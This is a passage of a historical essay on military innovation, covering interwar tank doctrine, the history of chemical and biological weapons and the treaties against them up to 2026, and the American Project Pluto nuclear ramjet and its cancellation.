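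The Soviet Union moved earlier and on a much larger scale. Its theorists developed "deep operations", in which massed artillery and infantry would break the enemy's front and tanks would advance through the gap to attack the rear. The army set up its first mechanised corps in 1932 and wrote the doctrine into its field regulations of 1936. By then the Soviet Union had more tanks than any other country.

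The Soviet leadership then reversed course. In June 1937 Stalin had Marshal Mikhail Tukhachevsky, the doctrine's main patron, shot on invented charges of treason, and the purge killed many of the officers who had developed the doctrine. Dmitry Pavlov, who had commanded Soviet tanks in the Spanish Civil War, reported that tanks should support infantry. In September 1939 two tank corps sent into eastern Poland ran short of fuel and blocked the roads. The high command abolished the large tank corps that November, only three months after General Georgy Zhukov had used massed tanks to surround a Japanese army at Khalkhin Gol in Mongolia.

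In the reversal, the army gave up the organisation and most of the people who knew how to use tanks, though the number of tanks did not fall.

### May 1940

The German historian Karl-Heinz Frieser, in *The Blitzkrieg Legend*, counts 2,439 German tanks at the start of the campaign in the west. France had 3,254 on its north-eastern front, and the British army there had about 310. More than half of the German tanks were light Panzer I and II models, armed only with machine guns or a 20-millimetre cannon.

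| Tank | Thickest armour | Main gun | Top speed | Crew in turret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Char B1 bis (France) | 60 mm | 75 mm in hull, 47 mm in turret | 28 km/h | 1 |
| Somua S35 (France) | 47 mm | 47 mm | 40 km/h | 1 |
| Renault R35 (France) | 43 mm | 37 mm | 20 km/h | 1 |
| Panzer III (Germany) | 30 mm | 37 mm | 40 km/h | 3 |
| Panzer IV (Germany) | 30 mm | 75 mm, short barrel | 40 km/h | 3 |

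French tanks had armour and guns as good as those of German tanks or better. On 16 May 1940 a single Char B1 bis drove through the village of Stonne, destroyed 13 German tanks and took about 140 hits, none of which penetrated its armour. But the commander of a French tank sat alone in the turret, where he had to load and fire the gun while directing his driver and watching the battle. The commander of a Panzer III or IV had a gunner and a loader in the turret with him. Almost every German tank had at least a radio receiver, while most French infantry tanks had no radio.

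The armies also distributed their tanks differently. Germany put all of its tanks into ten panzer divisions and sent seven of these through the Ardennes hills towards the river Meuse. France split its tanks between the armoured divisions, the cavalry and dozens of separate battalions that supported infantry. At Sedan, on 14 May, General Flavigny had a new armoured division ready to counter-attack the German crossing, but he spread its tanks along some 20 kilometres of front to block the roads. The next day, further north, two panzer divisions caught another French armoured division while it was waiting for fuel, and it lost most of its tanks.

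Tanks and doctrine only partly explain France's defeat in 1940. France had sent its best mobile troops into Belgium, away from the main attack, and German infantry crossed the Meuse under heavy air cover before the tanks followed. Most German divisions still moved on foot and with horses. French cavalry tanks fought well near Hannut in Belgium on 12 and 13 May, where commanders had kept two mechanised divisions together, so it is hard to blame the defeat on the tanks themselves.

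### What made armies change

Barry Posen argues in *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984) that armies rarely change by themselves, because a new doctrine upsets careers and routines. They change when a growing threat alarms civilian leaders enough to intervene, often with help from a dissenting officer. Churchill and Swinton fit this pattern in 1915. So does Britain in the 1930s, when ministers who feared bombing paid for fighters and radar and left the army underfunded. Germany fits less well, because although Hitler backed and funded the panzer divisions, the army had settled on mobile warfare a decade before he took power.

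France is harder to explain in this way, since no country had more reason to fear Germany. Its politicians responded in 1936 by approving a large rearmament programme, but the army used the money to buy more tanks for the old doctrine. Posen argues that the defensive doctrine was itself an answer to the threat, because it would gain time for Britain to help. This is plausible, but it uses the same cause to explain both change and the lack of it. Stalin's purge is a more serious problem for the argument, because a civilian leader's intervention destroyed an innovation that the army had already made.

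Stephen Rosen puts less weight on civilians and dissenters in *Winning the Next War* (1991). He argues that peacetime innovation succeeds when respected senior officers create a path to command for young officers who practise the new way of fighting. His best-known example is the US Navy, where aviators became eligible to command aircraft carriers. American tank officers had no such path after 1920, and George Patton, the most experienced of them, went back to the cavalry. Britain had a permanent Royal Tank Corps from 1923, but its officers had limited influence at the top of the army. Its most gifted trainer, Percy Hobart, lost his command in 1939 and was a corporal in the Home Guard, a volunteer defence force, when Churchill had him recalled.

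Guderian's career fits the theory too, since he rose from lieutenant colonel in 1931 to general of armoured troops in 1938. But Rosen expects this sort of change to take about a generation, and Germany went from three panzer divisions to ten in less than five years. Some panzer division commanders came from other arms, including Erwin Rommel, an infantryman who took over his division in February 1940 and led it across the Meuse three months later. Rapid expansion created openings for officers of all arms, who already shared a doctrine that tanks could fit into.

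Elizabeth Kier's *Imagining War* (1997) explains French doctrine by what officers believed. French left-wing politicians distrusted a professional army, which they thought might turn on the republic, and in 1928 they cut conscript service to one year. French officers were convinced that one-year soldiers could only defend or attack in small, controlled steps, so they adopted a doctrine of that kind, the methodical battle. German officers did not share that conviction. Kier's account explains why both French groups rejected de Gaulle's plan for a professional force. Politicians feared the soldiers, and generals did not want to split the army. The account is weaker at explaining why France kept the methodical battle after it returned to two years' service in 1935. Either the belief had outlasted the law that produced it, or something else was keeping the doctrine in place.

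One possible explanation is the way armies study their own experience. In *Military Innovation in the Interwar Period* (1996), edited by Williamson Murray and Allan Millett, Murray compares the British, French and German armies and stresses how honestly the Germans examined the First World War. Dozens of German committees began studying it in 1919. Britain did not appoint a comparable committee until 1932, and the army's chief then softened its findings before they circulated. After beating Poland in 1939, the German army wrote critical reports on its own performance and converted its four "light divisions", which had done poorly, into panzer divisions.

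The French had also studied the First World War carefully and reasonably concluded that firepower dominated the battlefield. They were less willing to revise that conclusion in light of new evidence. From 1935 General Maurice Gamelin, the head of the army, required officers to get approval before publishing on doctrine, much as the American infantry had silenced Eisenhower.

The sceptics' main defence for this period is that armies lacked money. Until 1932 British governments planned on the assumption that no major war would come for ten years, and the army could afford only a handful of the medium tank it wanted in the late 1920s. The historian J. P. Harris shows in *Men, Ideas and Tanks* (1995) that some British generals whom the tank enthusiasts mocked had approved the tank brigade and the first armoured division. Low adoption capacity, in Horowitz's sense, explains much of the British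 and American record. It does not explain the record of France, which paid for thousands of modern tanks, or why Germany, with no legal tanks and a small army, developed the ideas it later used.

The changes that followed the fall of France help separate these causes. In July 1940 the US Army created an Armored Force, with tanks, infantry and artillery under one command. Congress had not changed the Act of 1920, so the army called the new force a "service test". Army leaders could have done the same years earlier, so they had evidently been a greater obstacle than the law, though Congress was now also voting far more money. That month the Soviet high command began to form new mechanised corps, each with more than 1,000 tanks on paper. The corps had too few radios, spare parts and trained crews. When Germany invaded in June 1941, the Soviet army had over 20,000 tanks, several times as many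 as the Germans brought, and it lost most of them by the end of the year.

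## Chemical and biological weapons, 1850s to 2026

The armies that fought in France in May 1940 had poison gas but did not use it there, though all of them had used it heavily in the First World War. Most governments have since renounced chemical and biological weapons by treaty. But the Soviet Union secretly broke the ban on biological weapons, and Iraq, Syria and Russia have used chemical weapons against opponents who could not respond in kind.

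### Proposals refused before 1915

In 1854, during the Crimean War, the retired British admiral Lord Dundonald proposed attacking the Russian naval base at Cronstadt with the fumes of burning sulphur. He had offered the plan to earlier governments. According to an MP in a Commons debate of May 1855 (recorded in Hansard), two admirals who examined it in the reign of George IV thought he should take the secret to his grave for the good of the human race.

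The Admiralty's committee of 1854 raised a different objection. It consulted the scientist Michael Faraday, who replied in *Faraday to Thomas Byam Martin 7 August 1854* that the plan was correct in theory but that he could judge almost nothing else about it, because nobody had tried it on that scale. He added that defenders who expected the attack could protect themselves with respirators. Two days later the committee recommended refusal, and the First Lord of the Admiralty agreed. A year later, with Sevastopol still under siege, the prime minister, Lord Palmerston, was willing to let Dundonald try. He reasoned that success would save British and French lives, and that if the plan failed, Dundonald would take most of the ridicule. The city fell in September 1855, before anyone had tried the plan.

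The chemist Lyon Playfair proposed a shell that would release poison between the decks of enemy ships. According to the biographical article *Lyon Playfair*, the authorities rejected it because they considered it as dishonourable as poisoning the enemy's wells. Playfair thought the objection made no sense, since armies already fired shells full of molten metal.

In April 1862, during the American Civil War, the New York schoolteacher John Doughty wrote to the secretary of war suggesting an artillery shell filled with chlorine. Smart quotes the letter in *Chemical and Biological Warfare Research and Development During the Civil War*. Doughty had thought about the moral question for eight months and decided that his shell would make battles less bloody and more decisive. Nobody seems to have acted on the letter. Smart thinks it probably went to the army's chief of ordnance, James Ripley, whom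 one writer called "congenitally immune to new ideas". President Lincoln liked new weapons and often overrode such officers. Worthington (2021), in *Abraham Lincoln and the Tools of War*, reports that Doughty also sent Lincoln a diagram, but the army adopted none of the gas proposals that reached the president.

The Confederates were no keener on chemical shells. When Robert E. Lee's chief of artillery asked about "stink-shells" in 1864, the ordnance department replied that it had none but "will make if ordered", and he apparently ordered none. The Union army had by then issued a general order excluding poison from modern warfare, but Smart does not connect it with the fate of Doughty's shell, which looks more like neglect than refusal. Luke Blackburn, a Kentucky doctor who sympathised with the South, tried to start a yellow fever epidemic in the North by shipping infected clothing there.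 The plan could not have worked because mosquitoes carry the disease, though nobody knew that then.

The first international ban came before any army had a gas shell. The parties to the Hague Peace Conference's *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases* of 1899 gave up projectiles whose only purpose was to spread harmful gas. As with expanding bullets, the promise applied only in wars among the parties and lapsed if an outsider joined the war. Captain Mahan refused it for the United States, partly because nobody could yet know whether such shells would be cruel or decisive. Britain joined only in August 1907, according to its note of accession in the British foreign ministry's treaty archive (FCDO, 1907). Price and Tannenwald argue that most delegates accepted the declaration because they did not expect it to matter much.

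### Gas in the First World War

On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German troops released chlorine from steel cylinders upwind of the Allied trenches. The soldiers facing it fled and left a gap four miles wide. The German command had treated the attack as an experiment and had too few reserves to exploit it. Some German commanders had disliked the idea, including Crown Prince Rupprecht of Bavaria, who warned that the Allies would copy the method and that the prevailing wind favoured the Allies.

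Germany maintained that it had broken no rule, because cylinders are not projectiles, and British ministers privately saw the merit of this argument. *Preparing for Poison Warfare* (Schmidt, 2017) quotes the prime minister, Herbert Asquith, telling the king that the attack was "not perhaps an infraction of the literal terms" of the Hague declaration. Lord Kitchener, the war secretary, wanted the government's approval "before we fall to the level of the degraded Germans". British troops used gas at Loos that September, and when the wind changed it poisoned hundreds of their own men. According to Schmidt, Britain became the first state to break the literal wording of the declaration when it fired gas from mortars.

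Gas then became a routine weapon. By the end of the war a quarter of the artillery shells that both sides fired contained chemicals, according to the International Churchill Society (2022). The usual estimate is that gas injured about 1.3 million people and killed about 90,000, more than half of them Russians, whose army was slow to get good masks.

Most of the injured survived. Britain listed 180,983 soldiers as gassed, of whom at most 6,062, or 3.3 per cent, died, according to the disarmament website The Trench. Fritz Haber, the chemist who led the German gas programme, argued on such grounds that gas was more humane than flying metal. But masks and training kept the death rate down, and the Allies had no masks at Ypres. Simon Jones' *Edward Harrison, who gave his life developing protection against poison gas* is about the pharmacist who led much of the work on the British respirator and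 died days before the Armistice.

By 1917 a soldier who put on a good mask in time usually survived a gas attack. Armies came to use gas mainly to exhaust men who had to fight in masks and to slow enemy gunners. Germany regained some of the advantage in July 1917 with mustard gas, which burned the skin as well as the lungs. No gas attack produced a lasting breakthrough. This supports the view of Bret Devereaux of ACOUP that gas had little military value. But staffs on both sides kept ordering more of it until the last month of the war, so they probably saw some use in it.

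### The ban of 1925 and its limits

After the First World War, chemical manufacturers wanted tariffs and gas-warfare departments wanted to survive, so both exaggerated what gas would do in the next war. Price and Tannenwald argue that this campaign backfired, because opponents of gas used the same frightening forecasts to demand a ban. At the Washington naval conference of 1921 and 1922, a subcommittee of experts unanimously advised treating gas like any other weapon. Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, ignored this advice and pushed through a complete ban on first use. The delegates thought they were only repeating what the Hague declaration and the Treaty of Versailles already contained.

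The Washington treaty never came into force, but diplomats reused its ban on chemical warfare in the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which also banned germ warfare. States could still make and store both kinds of weapon. Price and Tannenwald conclude that the prohibition owes much to accident, and that the later agreements would probably have failed without the little-regarded declaration of 1899. Nobody can test these conclusions, but the record of what the delegates believed supports the first.

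Attitudes to gas were still unsettled. Senator David Reed complained that the Geneva Protocol would stop the United States from gassing "the next savage race" it fought and force it to use bayonets and shrapnel instead. The Senate did not approve the protocol until 1974.

Italy used mustard gas against Ethiopian soldiers and villagers in 1935 and 1936, although both countries had joined the Geneva Protocol. Italian officials argued that Ethiopia did not deserve the status of a civilised nation. Japan used gas in China from 1937. The Japanese army's Unit 731 killed thousands of prisoners in experiments with disease and spread plague in Chinese cities. After the war, the United States gave the unit's leaders immunity in return for their data.

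Neither Ethiopia nor China could retaliate with gas, which fits the view that fear of retaliation is what restrained states. Price and Tannenwald instead read the Ethiopian case as a sign that governments thought of the ban as a rule for wars between "civilised" powers. Both accounts predict gas in Ethiopia and caution in a war between European states, so the Ethiopian case can't show which is right.

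### Europe, 1939 to 1945

When the Second World War began, Britain and Germany promised each other not to use gas first. Few officers on either side expected the promise to hold. Germany had a secret advantage in tabun, the first nerve agent, which its chemists had discovered in 1936. The Allies had nothing comparable and did not know about nerve agents until they captured German shells in April 1945.

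In May 1943 Hitler discussed using gas against the Soviet army with his armaments minister, Albert Speer, and Otto Ambros, an executive of the chemical company IG Farben. Ambros advised against it because the Allies could make more gas. Hitler answered that Germany had a monopoly of the nerve agent tabun. Ambros told him, wrongly, that the Allies knew about tabun and could outproduce Germany in nerve agents too. According to the International Churchill Society, Ambros may have inferred this because American scientific journals published nothing on the subject, which was the result of military censorship.

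*Why Were Chemical Weapons Not Used in World War II?* (Legro 2000) finds that Germany could not yet deliver its new nerve agents when the war began, and that early victories and shortages of raw material then led it to neglect gas, apart from any fear of retaliation. By 1945 Germany had thousands of tonnes of the nerve agent tabun and was losing the war. Albert Speer testified at Nuremberg that Joseph Goebbels and two other Nazi leaders wanted to use gas in the final phase, and that the soldiers thought this insane because Allied bombers could reach every German city.

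Some writers attribute Hitler's decision not to use gas in battle to the British gas attack that temporarily blinded him in 1918. But any aversion he had to gas did not extend to victims who could not retaliate, since he had millions of people murdered with it in the death camps.

Allied leaders deliberately threatened to retaliate with gas. On 10 May 1942 Churchill announced that if Germany gassed Soviet troops, Britain would gas German cities. President Roosevelt made similar threats on behalf of all the Allies. Moon's *Pressing at the Limits* describes how the Hebrew Committee of National Liberation, a Jewish campaign group, treated these threats as credible. In September 1944 the committee asked the American chiefs of staff to threaten Germany with gas unless it stopped gassing Jews. The Allies never made that threat.

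Churchill came close to breaking the restraint. On 6 July 1944, with German V-1 flying bombs falling on London, he asked his chiefs of staff to think seriously about using gas, but only if it was a matter of life and death or would shorten the war by a year. The Herald's *Memo from Winston Churchill to General Ismay* shows him imagining asking them to "drench Germany with poison gas". He dismissed morality as a matter of fashion, like the length of women's skirts, and wrote that Germany had held back only because "they fear the retaliation". He wanted "sensible people" to study the question "in cold blood".

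The planners' report made an entirely military case against gas, according to Julian Lewis' *Churchill and Gas Warfare* (2013). They argued that gas would slow the Allied army, which was now advancing, and that Germany would retaliate against London. Churchill answered on 29 July that the report had not convinced him, but that he could not fight "the parsons and the warriors at the same time".

The planners also considered germ weapons. An article on Papers Past suggests that they might have decided differently if Britain's work on "N", the code name for anthrax, had been a year more advanced. Historians have disagreed about Churchill's role. The British politician Julian Lewis argues in *Churchill's Anthrax Bombs* that Churchill asked only about gas, and criticises the historian Barton Bernstein for overlooking documents in the British archives.

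### Deterrence, unreadiness or taboo

Fear of retaliation explains German behaviour well, though the fear was partly mistaken. The Allies could have retaliated massively with older gases, but they had no nerve agents.

Legro (1994), in *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II*, thinks that fear alone should have led states to use gas. Gas works best as a surprise, so each side had reason to strike first. He compares it with two other methods that governments had condemned between the wars, submarine attacks on merchant ships and the bombing of civilians. Leaders wanted limits on all three in 1939, but the other two limits broke down early in the war, partly because of accidents.

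Isolated gas incidents in the Second World War did not lead to wider gas use. Polish troops used mustard gas to defend a bridge at Jaslo in September 1939 and killed several Germans. The German command assumed that the Polish high command had not ordered it, and General Halder stopped the Foreign Ministry from using the incident for propaganda. In December 1943 German bombers attacking Bari, Italy, sank an American ship carrying 2,000 mustard bombs. According to Legro, the raid and the gas together killed some 1,000 civilians as well as soldiers. The Allies imposed censorship and, when the secret began to leak, prepared a statement repeating that they would not use gas first. When a German shell hit an Allied gas depot at Anzio, the Allied commander told his German opponent that the release was an accident, and the German officer believed him.

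Legro attributes this to military culture. The Royal Air Force believed in bombing and the German navy in sinking merchant ships, so each argued for escalation. Neither the British nor the German army liked gas. British officers resented civilian chemists and looked down on technical soldiers. German officers wanted fast attacks, which gas would slow down. The Royal Air Force preferred explosives and fire bombs. When one of its commanders recommended mustard gas in a draft article, the chiefs of staff made him delete the passage.

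Unlike deterrence, the theory explains why commanders worked so hard to excuse their enemies. It is weaker as a rival to deterrence, because Legro's own examples involve fear. Halder apparently worried that propaganda about Jaslo would start a gas war. In 1942 the British army ignored good evidence of Japanese gas in China because it thought India was vulnerable. Legro fairly answers that the chiefs still refused to accept the evidence in 1944, when India was safe. But culture also overlaps with military utility, since an officer who dislikes gas because it slows his tanks is also judging how useful it is.

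Lack of preparation is easier to test as an explanation, because readiness changed during the war. It mattered in 1939 and 1940, when Britain had little gas. Yet in June 1940, expecting invasion, the head of the British army, Sir John Dill, proposed using gas on the beaches. One of his generals objected that if Britain did so, "some of us would begin to wonder whether it really mattered which side won". Dill withdrew the proposal, but Churchill revived it within weeks and Britain prepared to use gas. Schmidt concludes that no lack of preparation would have stopped the Allies if they had needed gas militarily. The episode supports him, and also shows that the objection to gas was sincere and that the leadership would have overridden it to survive.

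The table compares the wars up to 1953 in which at least one side had a large supply of lethal gas.

| War | Better-supplied side | Could the enemy answer in kind? | Did that side use lethal gas? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Front, 1915–18 | Germany at first | Yes, within five months | Yes |
| Ethiopia, 1935–36 | Italy | No | Yes |
| China, 1937–45 | Japan | Hardly | Yes |
| Europe, 1939–45 | Both | Yes | No |
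| Pacific, 1941–45 | United States | Hardly, by 1945 | No |
| Korea, 1950–53 | United States | Only with Soviet help | No |

The Pacific war is the best evidence for a taboo. By 1945 the United States had burned Japanese cities, and Japan had little means of replying with gas. Bernstein writes in *Why We Didn’t Use Poison Gas in World War II* (American Heritage, 1985) that Americans had slowly redefined morality to allow the deliberate bombing of civilians, and that Generals George Marshall and Douglas MacArthur wanted to use gas. Marshall argued in May 1945 that it was no less humane than flamethrowers. But Roosevelt had publicly promised in 1943 never to use gas first, and nobody reversed that promise before Japan surrendered.

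Price's account can therefore explain restraint in a case where officers wanted the weapon and had little to fear. The taboo he describes was weaker than the word suggests, since Marshall and Churchill both discussed gas freely, and a longer war might have ended it. Fear of retaliation probably explains Germany's restraint better, while both causes are needed to explain Britain's. Scharre and Lamberth point to the simplicity of the "no gas" rule, which helped in every theatre because each side knew what the other expected and could tell when someone had broken the rule.

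### Giving up germ weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and destroy its stocks. It would not use them even in response to a biological attack. He promised only that the United States would not be the first to use lethal chemical weapons.

The defence secretary, Melvin Laird, had requested the review that led to this decision. The army's open-air testing had embarrassed the government, especially after some 6,000 sheep died near a proving ground in Utah in 1968. The government also faced opposition to its use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep the ability to make germ weapons. Nixon's scientific advisers replied that germs act slowly and unpredictably and that the United States did not need them to deter anyone. Nixon said in private that "we'll nuke 'em" if anyone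 used germs against America.

Nuclear weapons were thus the substitute. The biologist Matthew Meselson, who advised the government, also argued that because germ weapons could in principle kill on a huge scale at low cost, developing them would show poorer states a cheap way to threaten the United States. American trials in the 1960s had suggested that the weapons might work over large areas, so Nixon was not simply giving up a useless weapon. Like Britain when it tried to ban bombing in 1907, the United States had an interest in discouraging a weapon that would help its rivals more than itself.

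Nixon acted before the Soviet Union had agreed to a ban, but an agreement followed. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in 1975, bars states from developing, making or storing biological agents except for peaceful purposes such as vaccines. The treaty has no inspectors. A state that suspects another of breaking the treaty can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

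The Soviet Union signed the convention while expanding its biological weapons programme. From about 1973 much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian pharmaceutical organisation, and the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, whose deaths Soviet officials blamed on tainted meat. Meselson at first found that explanation plausible, but American intelligence did not.

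The evidence came from insiders and victims' families rather than from inspections. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk deaths. Meselson then led a team to the city, interviewed families and mapped where the victims had been. The team's 1994 paper showed that nearly all of them had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

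Many Soviet officials had assumed that the Americans were cheating too. Some had good reason, because American intelligence had fed Moscow false reports about secret American weapons research. An inspection system might have reduced suspicion on both sides, though germ programmes are hard to inspect because they use the same equipment as vaccine plants and a laboratory can grow a new stock from a small sample.

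The United States kept to its renunciation after the Soviet programme was discovered, although armies often cite an enemy's cheating as a reason to resume. It had never made its decision conditional on reciprocity, and it still had nuclear weapons. Efforts to strengthen the treaty have gone less well. Russia, Britain and the United States agreed in 1992 to exchange visits, but the arrangement broke down within a few years. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection agreement, arguing that it would expose company secrets and still miss cheats. In its compliance reports, the United States has continued to accuse Russia of running an offensive programme, which Russia denies. In September 2025 President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that his government would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system.

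### Iraq and the chemical convention

Iraq used mustard gas and nerve agents against Iranian troops from 1983, and against its own Kurdish citizens. In March 1988 its aircraft killed several thousand people in a gas attack on the Kurdish town of Halabja, the largest use of chemical weapons since the First World War, according to ACOUP. Iranian soldiers had poor protection, and Iran could do little to retaliate. The Security Council criticised Iraq but did not punish it, and the United States, which feared an Iranian victory, kept giving Iraq military intelligence.

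Price and Tannenwald nevertheless see signs of a stronger norm. In 1915 Germany openly defended gas as humane. Iraq did not admit using it until the last year of its war with Iran, and then claimed an exception for self-defence while supporting the general rule against it. Its foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, told Europeans that they lived on a "civilized continent" and saw the matter differently. Iraq's acceptance of the rule was a modest achievement, however, because it kept using gas.

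In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq had large chemical stocks but used none against the American-led coalition. The coalition's troops had masks and protective suits, and the American secretary of state, James Baker, had warned Iraq's foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, of severe revenge. Iraq also had germ weapons, which UN inspectors exposed only in 1995. Iraq had used chemical weapons against Iran in the 1980s, and its restraint in 1991 fits reciprocity better than a change of heart.

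The Gulf War helped diplomats finish the Chemical Weapons Convention, which they had been discussing for years. States signed it in January 1993, and it took effect in 1997. Members must destroy their existing chemical weapons and may not make, keep or use any, even in reply to a chemical attack. The treaty thus replaced the old arrangement, in which states threatened to answer gas with gas. Members may keep tear gas for police work but may not use it as a method of warfare.

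The Chemical Weapons Convention created an inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. Members declare their weapons and the plants that handle certain chemicals. Inspectors check the declarations, watch the destruction of weapons and visit civilian factories. Any member can also demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspected site in another member state, and the organisation's executive council can stop it only by a three-quarters vote. No member has demanded one, partly because a visit that found nothing would embarrass the accuser.

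Eight states declared a total of about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, most of it Russian and American. Both countries missed the final destruction deadline of 2012. Russia finished destroying its declared stock in 2017 and the United States in July 2023. The legal scholar Lena Trabucco, writing for the Hoover Institution, credits this success to both inspectors and near-universal condemnation, and notes that inspectors can count chemical stocks. It also helped that by the 1990s the great powers had better weapons for almost every job, and that old gas shells were dangerous and expensive to keep. By then, campaigners against blinding lasers were citing the ban on gas as a precedent.

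### Syria and Russia

On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying sarin, a nerve agent, hit rebel-held suburbs of Damascus and killed hundreds of people. The United States estimated 1,429 deaths, but other estimates are much lower. President Barack Obama threatened air strikes. Russia and the United States then agreed on a plan under which Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other states removed and destroyed.

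Price (2013) argued in *Taboo or Not Taboo* that the attack was strengthening the norm, since both sides denied responsibility and Syria had joined the ban. Later events weakened his argument. Syrian forces kept using chlorine, which has many civilian uses, and inspectors repeatedly found gaps in Syria's declaration of its chemical weapons. International investigators held the government responsible for a sarin attack at Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. Russia then vetoed the renewal of their mandate, so the members of the OPCW gave the organisation the power to identify those responsible for attacks. In 2023 it found that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped chlorine on Douma in April 2018, killing 43 people. Syria lost its OPCW voting rights in 2021, but the attacks had not caused the government to lose the war. Rebels overthrew it in December 2024, and the new authorities invited the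 inspectors to look for any remaining chemical weapons.

Russia's record shows that destroying declared stocks does not prove that a state has given up all its chemical weapons. The Soviet Union secretly developed a family of nerve agents known as Novichok, which Russia did not declare. In 2018 attackers used one against the former spy Sergei Skripal in the English city of Salisbury. He survived, but a local woman, Dawn Sturgess, died. The OPCW confirmed the type of poison. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence, and Russia denied involvement.

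In May 2024 the United States concluded that Russian troops in Ukraine had used tear gas and chloropicrin, a choking agent used in the First World War. Dutch and German intelligence agencies reported in July 2025 that such attacks had become widespread. In three reports between November 2024 and June 2025, the OPCW confirmed tear gas in samples from Ukrainian front-line positions, but its missions had no mandate to say who had used it. Russia denies the charge and accuses Ukraine of doing the same. In November 2023 Russia failed for the first time to win re-election to the OPCW's executive council.

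These attacks qualify the claim that modern armies have no use for gas. Devereaux contrasts static armies with armies that move fast and combine many weapons. In Ukraine both sides have dug in, and Russian soldiers, by the American account, use chemicals to drive defenders out of shelter. The amounts are small compared with the shells and drones that do most of the killing. Ukraine has no chemical weapons to retaliate with, so the case also fits the reciprocity explanation. Russia's denials fit Price's view that governments no longer dare to defend gas openly, but denying the attacks is easy, and they have continued.

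In February 2026 Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden announced that their laboratories had found a frog toxin in samples from the body of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, who died in prison in 2024. They reported Russia to the OPCW for breaking the Chemical Weapons Convention. Russia rejected the finding.

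## The nuclear ramjet, 1957 to 2026

In 1964 the American government dropped a nuclear-powered missile, although its engine had worked in every test, because it already had ballistic missiles that could reach the same targets. President Nixon could give up germ weapons in 1969 for a similar reason, since the United States had nuclear weapons that served the same purpose. Russia has since built its own nuclear-powered missile, which it says flew for 15 hours in October 2025.

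### How the engine works

A jet engine compresses air, heats it and lets it expand out of the back, which pushes the aircraft forward. Most jet engines compress the air with spinning blades and heat it by burning fuel. A ramjet needs no blades, because its high speed compresses the air in the intake. Rockets have to bring it up to that speed first.

In a nuclear ramjet, air flows through thousands of narrow channels in a hot reactor, which heats it without burning anything. The reactor uses so little uranium that fuel hardly limits the missile's range. Heat and radiation limit it instead, by slowly ruining the missile's other parts.

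The published figures for the main American test show how much the reactor heated the air. Hecla and Kemp (2026), in *Modeling the Performance of the Burevestnik Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile*, give its power as 460 megawatts. A fact sheet from the Nevada National Security Site, where the test took place, puts the airflow at about a ton (907 kilograms) a second. Warming a kilogram of air by one degree Celsius at these temperatures takes about 1,150 joules. The rise in temperature is the power divided by the other two figures:

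460,000,000 ÷ (907 × 1,150) ≈ 440 °C

The air entered at about 570 °C, the temperature it would reach in the intake of a missile flying at three times the speed of sound. A rise of about 440 °C would therefore have brought it to roughly 1,010 °C. The Nevada fact sheet gives a higher power, 513 megawatts, which would make the rise about 490 °C.

### Project Pluto

The Air Force and the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran American nuclear research, began Project Pluto in January 1957. No country had yet successfully tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and the United States relied on bombers to reach the Soviet Union. Radar could detect high-flying bombers from far away, but it could detect a low-flying missile only once the missile came over the horizon, about 40 kilometres away according to *Russia’s Nuclear-Powered Burevestnik Missile*, an analysis from the Washington think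 tank CSIS. At Mach 3 a missile covers that distance in about 40 seconds. But air is thick near the ground, and a missile burning ordinary fuel could not have kept up that speed for thousands of kilometres.

The Air Force called its missile SLAM, for Supersonic Low-Altitude Missile. *Vought SLAM (Pluto)* (Parsch, 2003) describes a wingless tube 27 metres long that would fly 300 metres above the ground at Mach 3.5. It would carry between 14 and 26 thermonuclear warheads and throw them upwards one at a time, to give it a few seconds to escape each explosion. It could circle at high altitude until ordered to attack or turn back. It would navigate by comparing the ground below with stored radar maps, a method that later American cruise missiles also used.

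The Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in Livermore, California, designed the reactors, which it named Tory. Their walls had to reach at least 1,200 °C. Most metals lose their strength at such temperatures, and graphite deteriorates quickly in hot air. The engineers chose beryllium oxide, a brittle ceramic, and spent much of the budget on preventing it from breaking. The reactor held about 500,000 pencil-shaped fuel elements.

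Running a Tory reactor made it so radioactive that an automated railway carried it between the test stand and the building where machines took it apart. To simulate flight, the test crew stored a million pounds of compressed air in 25 miles of oil-well pipe and blew it over 14 million hot steel balls to heat it. The supply was enough for about eight minutes at a ton a second.

Tory II-A, a trial engine too heavy to fly, ran for a few seconds on 14 May 1961. Tory II-C, which was light enough for a missile, ran at full power for five minutes in May 1964 and produced more than 35,000 pounds of thrust. Parsch dates that run to 20 May, and a magazine article from the time dates it to 22 May.

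### The quarrel in Washington

The engineers could now learn little more from ground tests, and the government had to decide whether to fly the engine. *Pluto* (1964), a sympathetic article in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes the argument. The Defense Department, under Robert McNamara, wanted to keep spending about $20 million a year to advance the technology, without saying that it needed the missile. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw nuclear work for Congress, had supported Pluto for years and thought this policy wasteful. Theodore Merkle, who led the project at Livermore, had said in 1958 that the engineers already knew enough to build the engine and that it was "just a question of do you want it or not?"

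In April 1964 the Joint Committee tried to force a decision on the project. It cut $1.5 million from the $8 million the Atomic Energy Commission had requested for the coming year, which left enough to test Tory II-C but not to start on its successor. It warned that the project should end unless the government decided within a year to flight-test the engine.

The House Appropriations Committee went further on 11 June. It accepted that the full-power run had proved that the reactor worked, but saw this as a reason to stop, because no military system required such an engine. It cut another $5.5 million and left $1 million for "mothballing". Representative Melvin Price objected that the Air Force had told Congress every year that it needed a low-flying supersonic aircraft, with or without a crew. The Defense Department had never made this a formal requirement.

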